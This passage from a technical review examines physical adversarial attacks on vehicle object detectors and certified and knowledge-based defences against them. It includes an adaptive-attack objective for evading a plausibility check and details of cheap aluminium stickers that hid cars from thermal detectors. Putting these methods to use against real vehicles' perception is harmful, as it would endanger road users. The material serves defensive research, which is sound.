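However, the errors are correlated, because a glossy logo that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If the chance of another is 90%, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, barely lower than the 1% for a single frame. The table assumes that an attack is present in 1 of every 10,000 three-frame sequences.

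| When the check raises an alarm | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one suspicious frame | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| After three, if errors are independent | 86% | 0.0001% | 98.8% |
| After three, if false alarms persist | 86% | 0.81% | 1.0% |

Recognition errors can last just as long. Zimmer and colleagues found that during one drive past an attacked sign, the network gave the same wrong answer for 163 frames, apart from one brief change. A check for sudden changes of class would have flagged almost nothing.

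Two frames provide more independent evidence when the view has changed between them. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car moves less than half a metre between frames, so a sign 25 metres away looks almost the same in both. After a full second the view is noticeably different, and a highlight that interfered with the check may have moved, but the car has covered 14 of the 25 metres.

A different kind of sensor can provide independent evidence sooner. Lidar measures shape directly, so a confusing highlight on a bollard need not affect its measurements, and it can distinguish a real bollard from a flat board in any light. It would be much less useful for detecting a thin sticker on a car door, which hardly changes the door's shape.

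## Where the defence fails and how it compares with others

A reflection-based defence can fail because its physical model is wrong for the scene, it estimates the shape or the light badly, or an attacker designs a sticker to evade it. These failures need different remedies. A better model of wet paint does not correct a wrong estimate of the lamp's direction, and improving both the model and the estimate does not stop a sticker that obeys the law of reflection.

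### When the physical model is wrong

Lambert's law works well for matte objects under distant lights. It fails for car windows, where light from the seats behind the glass and light from the sky reflected in it add up in the same pixel. Rain leaves a shiny film on matte paint and darkens porous surfaces such as concrete, so an albedo measured on a dry day is too high on a wet one.

At night the lamps are close to the objects they light. Suppose a street lamp stands 2 m in front of one end of a flat, evenly painted metal panel. At a point 2 m further along the panel, the light has travelled 2.83 m and arrives at 45°, so the brightness is (2/2.83)² × cos 45° = 0.35 of its value directly opposite the lamp. A program that assumes a distant lamp predicts equal brightness across the panel, so it can only attribute the difference to darker paint or a curve in the metal.

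Developers can add nearby lamps, gloss and glass to the model, but each one adds unknowns. A model flexible enough to fit every real street may also fit a flat picture of a pedestrian, in which case the defence would not flag it.

### When the estimates are wrong

The correct reflection law still gives wrong predictions when its inputs are wrong. Suppose a detector correctly identifies a matte bollard lit from the direction of the camera, but the plausibility check uses the wrong lamp position. The table shows the resulting brightness mismatch, calculated at the same five points as before.

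| Error in the lamp's direction | Mismatch for a real bollard |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0% |
| 10° | 15% |
| 20° | 30% |
| 30° | 44% |

A flat board made to look like a bollard had a mismatch of 27% when the lamp's direction was known exactly. An error of 20° in that direction therefore makes the real bollard look more suspicious than the fake one. Turning all the surface normals by 20° has the same effect, because shading depends only on the angle between the surface and the light. The single-image methods in the *Stanford-ORB* benchmark had errors equivalent to 45° or more on real objects.

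Researchers can check whether failures come from the reflection model or from poor estimates of shape and lighting by giving the program the true shape, measured with a scanner, and the true lighting, measured with a chrome ball. This removes the failures caused by poor estimates, so any that remain point to the model.

### When the opponent knows the defence

An adaptive attack includes the defence in the search for a pattern. Against a plausibility check, the attacker could look for the pattern $p$ that minimises

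$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{light, view}}\Big[c(x'_p) + \lambda \max\big(0,\ D(x'_p) - \tau\big)\Big]$$

where $x'_p$ is the image with the sticker, $c$ is the detector's confidence in the object, $D$ is the mismatch and $\tau$ is the threshold for an alarm. The second term is zero while the check stays quiet and grows when the pattern would trigger it. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about alarms. If the defence contains a step with no usable slope, such as counting shapes, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation or search using only the outputs.

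For a matte sticker on a car door, the second term barely constrains the attacker, because a check that fits an albedo to each painted area lets such a sticker pass. A stricter check could reject unusual albedos, which would limit the attacker's choice of colours. This may not stop the attack, since Shao's patches with a quarter of the normal brightness range still fooled a classifier in about three-quarters of photographs.

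Training with a reflection prior changes the network's weights, and stickers designed for the old weights may fail against the new ones for reasons unrelated to reflection. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stop-sign stickers for YOLO v2, and the success rate dropped on Faster R-CNN even though it had no defence. A defended detector tested only on old stickers could show the same drop, and an attacker could reverse it by searching for new stickers that fool the defended detector.

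Testing a detector against an attack gives only an upper limit on its robustness, because a stronger attack might do more damage. If a detector finds 80% of objects despite one set of stickers, its recall against the most damaging stickers possible is at most 80%. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) warns that most defences against patches that hide objects rely on rules of thumb, and that stronger adaptive attacks could defeat them.

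### Attackers can render too

Rendering helps attackers as much as defenders. A differentiable renderer calculates how each pixel would change if the object's shape or colour changed slightly, so an attacker can work backwards from the detector's confidence to find the change that lowers it most.

*3DGAA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to design whole adversarial cars. It represents a car as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. Fourteen numbers describe each blob: three for position, four for rotation, three for size, three for colour and one for opacity. The program renders the car from many viewpoints, adds noise, colour shifts, shadows and random obstructions, and adjusts the blobs to lower the detector's confidence. A penalty on changes in the blobs' position, size and rotation keeps the car close to its original shape.

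In the main comparison, the attack reduced mAP from 87.21% to 7.38%, while the strongest earlier attack reduced it to 33.56%. The search took about a minute on one graphics card. The researchers also tried the attack on miniature cars in front of a real camera. Since the attack can change the car's shape as well as its colour, a defence can't assume that the surface normals under the pattern still match the original car's.

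The renderer draws shadows as dark overlays and simulates changes in lighting by randomly varying brightness and contrast. It does not calculate reflection from surface normals and materials, so the results show what a search through a renderer can achieve, but not how much an attacker gains from accurate reflection physics. An attacker could swap in a physically based renderer and keep the same search.

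### The car that looked cold

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, attacked detectors by changing a material property. The heat radiation that a thermal camera records depends on a surface's temperature and on its emissivity, the fraction of an ideal emitter's radiation that the surface gives off. Emissivity is about 0.8 for a car's bodywork and 0.1 for aluminium. An opaque surface also reflects radiation from its surroundings, so the total is approximately

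$$M = \epsilon\,\sigma T^4 + (1-\epsilon)\,\sigma T_s^4$$

where $\epsilon$ is the emissivity, $\sigma$ is a physical constant, and $T$ and $T_s$ are the temperatures of the surface and its surroundings in kelvin. Take bodywork at 40 °C in surroundings at 25 °C. If a camera converts the radiation straight to a temperature, the bare car appears to be at 37 °C, but aluminium film at the same 40 °C appears to be at 27 °C. The film looks almost as cool as the background without cooling the car.

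Zhu and colleagues photographed a Mercedes-Benz A200L with an infrared camera and wrapped the images around a three-dimensional model of the car. A program then searched for the shapes and positions of five stickers that would best hide the car from Faster R-CNN when viewed from all sides and above. It randomly varied the stickers' position, outline and grey level to allow for errors in cutting and sticking. The researchers cut the stickers from 0.08 mm film and put them on two real cars. Each sticker cost about $0.20 and took about 13 minutes to make. The table shows the share of cars the detector missed in 3,688 images from open-air and underground car parks.

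| | Engine running | Engine off for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial stickers | 91.49% | 88.42% |
| Stickers with random shapes | 6.21% | 5.72% |
| No stickers | 0.66% | 1.86% |

The random stickers used the same aluminium, so hiding the car depended on the stickers' shapes and positions, not just the material. In simulation, the same design hid the car from six other detectors in 73% to 96% of cases. Five existing defences, including adversarial training, only reduced the attack's simulated success rate against Faster R-CNN from 96% to between 89% and 95%.

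The stickers obey the laws of radiation but contradict the assumption that the outside of a car has a high emissivity. Knowledge-guided adversarial training similarly relies on the usual order of brightness between classes, which aluminium film could change. Nobody has reported testing these stickers against this method.

Visible-light priors contain assumptions of the same kind. A prior might favour common paint colours, moderate gloss or a small palette, but an attacker can violate such assumptions with chrome film or retroreflective tape. The prior is still useful against chance occlusion, because objects such as passing lorries are not designed to exploit it. Against an attacker, only limits that no available material can break are dependable, and a thin matte sticker meets all of them.

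### When added knowledge helps

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) derives conditions under which extra knowledge makes a network more robust. Its system, KEMLP, combines a main network with auxiliary models that detect simpler evidence, such as the octagonal shape of a stop sign. A permissive rule infers the class from the evidence, while a preventative rule requires the evidence for that class, as in "a stop sign must be octagonal". The system learns a weight for each model from data and chooses the answer with the highest weighted support.

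Gürel and colleagues describe an auxiliary model by its truth rate $\alpha$ and its false rate $\epsilon$. These are how often it supplies its evidence when that evidence is correct and when it is wrong. They then consider a main network that is always right on clean images and always wrong under attack, with $n$ auxiliary models of each kind that are all equally good. If the two classes are equally common and the models make independent errors, the accuracy averaged over clean and attacked images is at least

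$$1 - e^{-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2}$$

With a truth rate of 0.8 and a false rate of 0.2, this guarantees 51% with one model of each kind, 88% with three of each and 97% with five of each. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, five of each guarantee only 10%, which is too low to be useful. Adding knowledge also cannot improve a main network that is already perfect.

The formula shows why a reflection check is poor evidence about real stickers. If the check raises an alarm for 1% of clean cars and 1% of cars with a matte sticker, $\alpha$ equals $\epsilon$ and the guarantee is zero however many of these checks the system has. The same check could still help to tell a bollard from a flat board if it estimates the light well. But the assumption of independent errors fails if several checks share one estimate of the light, because they will go wrong together. It also fails if an attacker targets the main network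 and the auxiliary models at the same time.

KEMLP did well in tests on traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of stop signs classified correctly under a physical sticker attack.

| Main network | Alone | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5 | 87.5 |
| Adversarial training, medium strength | 37.5 | 90 |
| Training against adversarial occlusion | 90 | 100 |

The weakest network gained the most. All the scores are multiples of 2.5, which suggests the test used only about 40 images. In a larger test, KEMLP raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8% under a moderate attack that made small changes to every pixel, but lowered it from 99.4% to 98.3% when there was no attack.

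These white-box attacks targeted only the main network. Gürel and colleagues also attacked a network trained to imitate the whole pipeline, but an attacker with full access to every part could mount a stronger attack. KEMLP classifies signs already cropped from the image, so its results do not show that a detector would find them.

### A reported case of harm

Knowledge can also change a detector's correct answer to a wrong one. *Knowledge-Aware Object Detection in Traffic Scenes* (Nies, Rizvi and colleagues, 2024) adjusted detectors' outputs using knowledge of which classes tend to appear together. The knowledge came from the training images, the public database ConceptNet, or both. The software moves the scores of related classes closer together and penalises large changes to the original output.

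With one car and one bus, a simplified version minimises

$$(1-w)(a-b)^2 + w\big[(a-0.9)^2 + (b-0.3)^2\big]$$

where 0.9 and 0.3 are the original scores for the car and the bus, $a$ and $b$ are the new ones, and $w$ is the trust placed in the detector. With $w = 0.5$, the car falls to 0.7 and the bus rises to 0.5. That helps if the bus is real. If it is a false detection, the knowledge has made the error worse.

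The measurements by Nies and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that external knowledge "may have a detrimental impact" on advanced architectures such as transformers. On street scenes, the adjustments changed Faster R-CNN's mAP of 25.35 by at most 0.34 points and raised its recall by up to 0.28. For the transformer-based detector DETR, two of the three methods lowered mAP from 21.84 to 21.81 and slightly raised recall. The third method's mAP is listed as 21.58, but an earlier report of the same work puts the loss at only 0.038 points, so one of the two figures is wrong. DETR also scored lower than Faster R-CNN overall, so the comparison provides little evidence about stronger detectors.

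The concern may come from an odd result in that earlier report, *Semantic Information for Object Detection* (Nies, 2023). Setting $w$ above 1 gives the knowledge a negative weight, so the software pushes related scores apart. With DETR, this raised mAP to 22.19 for one method and slightly lowered recall. Nies warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the effect was small and had no firm mathematical basis.

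Neither study included an attack, and knowing that cars and buses share streets is very different from knowing how paint reflects light. Still, the example shows a risk for a reflection prior, which could worsen a good detector's scores by pulling them towards a poor estimate of the shading. The detector may also have already learned whatever is reliable in that estimate.

### Masking without physics

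Certified defences, which use no knowledge of reflection, come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result for a particular image or object, even if the attacker knows the defence completely. The proof gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas a test with a particular attack gives an upper bound.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, developed such a defence for image classifiers. It covers parts of the image with a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. Suppose a sticker makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, and the set contains 36 masks:

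1. The program classifies the image 36 times, each time with one mask. If all the answers agree, it accepts them. Here two masks hide the whole sticker and give "stop", while the other 34 give "speed limit".
2. It takes a mask that disagreed with the majority and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. The first mask already hides the sticker, so all 36 answers should be "stop", and the program outputs "stop".
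3. If a disagreeing mask leaves the sticker visible, one of the added masks will hide it and change the answer. The program then discards that mask's answer. If it discards every disagreeing answer, it returns the majority.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. If all 666 labels are correct, no single patch that the masks can cover will change the final label.

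On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, within the 80–90% range of leading undefended classifiers at the time. It certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, or about 32 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel image. It gives no guarantee for the other images, though it may still classify many of them correctly. The defender also needs a cautious estimate of the patch's size.

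*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that list several kinds of object in one image, and still treats PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single labels. Neither method outputs bounding boxes. Defending against larger patches requires larger masks, and using more masks means running the network more times.

ObjectSeeker protects detectors against patches of unknown size and shape. It divides the image with evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse. A line that misses the patch leaves one side of the image free of it. If enough of the object lies on that side, an ordinary detector can find it. ObjectSeeker then removes boxes that duplicate those from the full image, merges the rest, and adds them to the output.

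Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker lowers performance on clean images by about 1%. On three datasets, it certified 10 to 40 percentage points more objects than DetectorGuard, the only earlier certified defence against hiding patches. DetectorGuard certified only about 30% of objects in one of these datasets and 10% in another, even when the patch was small and far from the object.

The guarantee is weaker than a normal detection. It requires a box of the right class that covers more than a chosen share $T$ of the true box:

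$$\frac{\text{area shared by the two boxes}}{\text{area of the true box}} > T$$

A box around the front third of a car would pass with $T = 0.2$. So would a box around the whole street, because the formula does not penalise excess area. Such a detection may be enough for a vehicle to slow down, but not for it to steer closely around the car.

The main guarantee also covers only one patch. Two stickers at opposite ends of a car can defeat the method, because a line between them leaves one in each half. Zhu and colleagues' car had five stickers, and many views would show more than one. Natural occlusion also reduces the protection. If a lorry already hides the rear half of a car and a mask hides the front, no part of the car is left to detect. Because the program keeps extra boxes from the masked images, it does not protect against a patch that causes a false detection.

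Masking also requires running the detector many times. Ten vertical and ten horizontal lines produce 40 masked images. Including the original image, that makes 41 runs per frame, or 1,230 per second at 30 frames per second. Computers can process the masked images in parallel, but a car would need far more computing power than it would for an ordinary detector.

| | KEMLP | PatchCleanser | ObjectSeeker |
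|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sign classification | Image classification | Object detection |
| Main assumption | Accurate auxiliary models with independent errors | One patch of roughly known size | One patch that leaves enough of the object visible |
| Guarantee | Average accuracy, if the assumptions hold | Correct class for certified images | Box covering part of each certified object |
| Clean images | 98.3%, against 99.4% without it | 83.9% correct on ImageNet | About 1% worse |
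| Extra computation | Several auxiliary models | Dozens of runs per image | Dozens of runs per image |

### Finding a patch and filling it in

Locating the patch and covering only that area takes less computation. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, trained one network to do both. One branch detects edges that don't fit their surroundings, and another detects regions that produce unusually strong responses deep inside a network. The system then fills the suspect region by extending the surrounding image into it. It is trained to restore both the original pixels and the original internal responses.

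On traffic signs, Chen and Wei report an average improvement in accuracy of 57%, compared with 37% for earlier defences. The method gives no guarantee. An attacker could search for a pattern with softer edges and weaker internal responses, just as they could search for one that passes a reflection check. But strong internal responses are more closely tied to the attack than shading is, because an adversarial pattern usually produces them and an ordinary logo need not. The method learns to fill the gap from images alone. Knowledge of reflection might make the filled region more realistic by continuing the door's shading across it.

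### The missing experiment

No known published study has tested a visible-light detector with a reflection prior against both occlusion and real stickers. Such a study could start with four versions of one detector, trained on the same photographs for the same time.

| Version | Addition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Baseline |
| Augmented | Pasted occluders and stickers in training | Shows what ordinary training achieves |
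| Reflection | A loss for predicting albedo and shading | Tests the prior |
| Scrambled | The same loss, with albedo and shading targets from unrelated images | Shows whether correct physics matters |

If the scrambled version did as well as the reflection version, the benefit would come from having an extra task and not from the physics.

The researchers would photograph real cars, bollards and road signs in sun, cloud and rain, and at night. They would cover equal areas of each object with an ordinary obstacle, a harmless print and an adversarial sticker. The signs would also help test whether the prior works through shape, because if it does, it should help less on a flat sign than on a car or a bollard.

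The researchers would first test each version with stickers designed for the plain detector, then with new ones designed for that version using the same number of search steps. The second test matters most, because a version that resists the old stickers but fails against the new ones has only made the attacker repeat the search. For each version, they would report recall at a fixed number of false detections per frame, accuracy on uncovered objects, and speed.

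The test would also need enough photographs for about 385 independent trials per version, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Video frames from one drive past a sign are not independent, so 385 of them would count as little more than a single trial.
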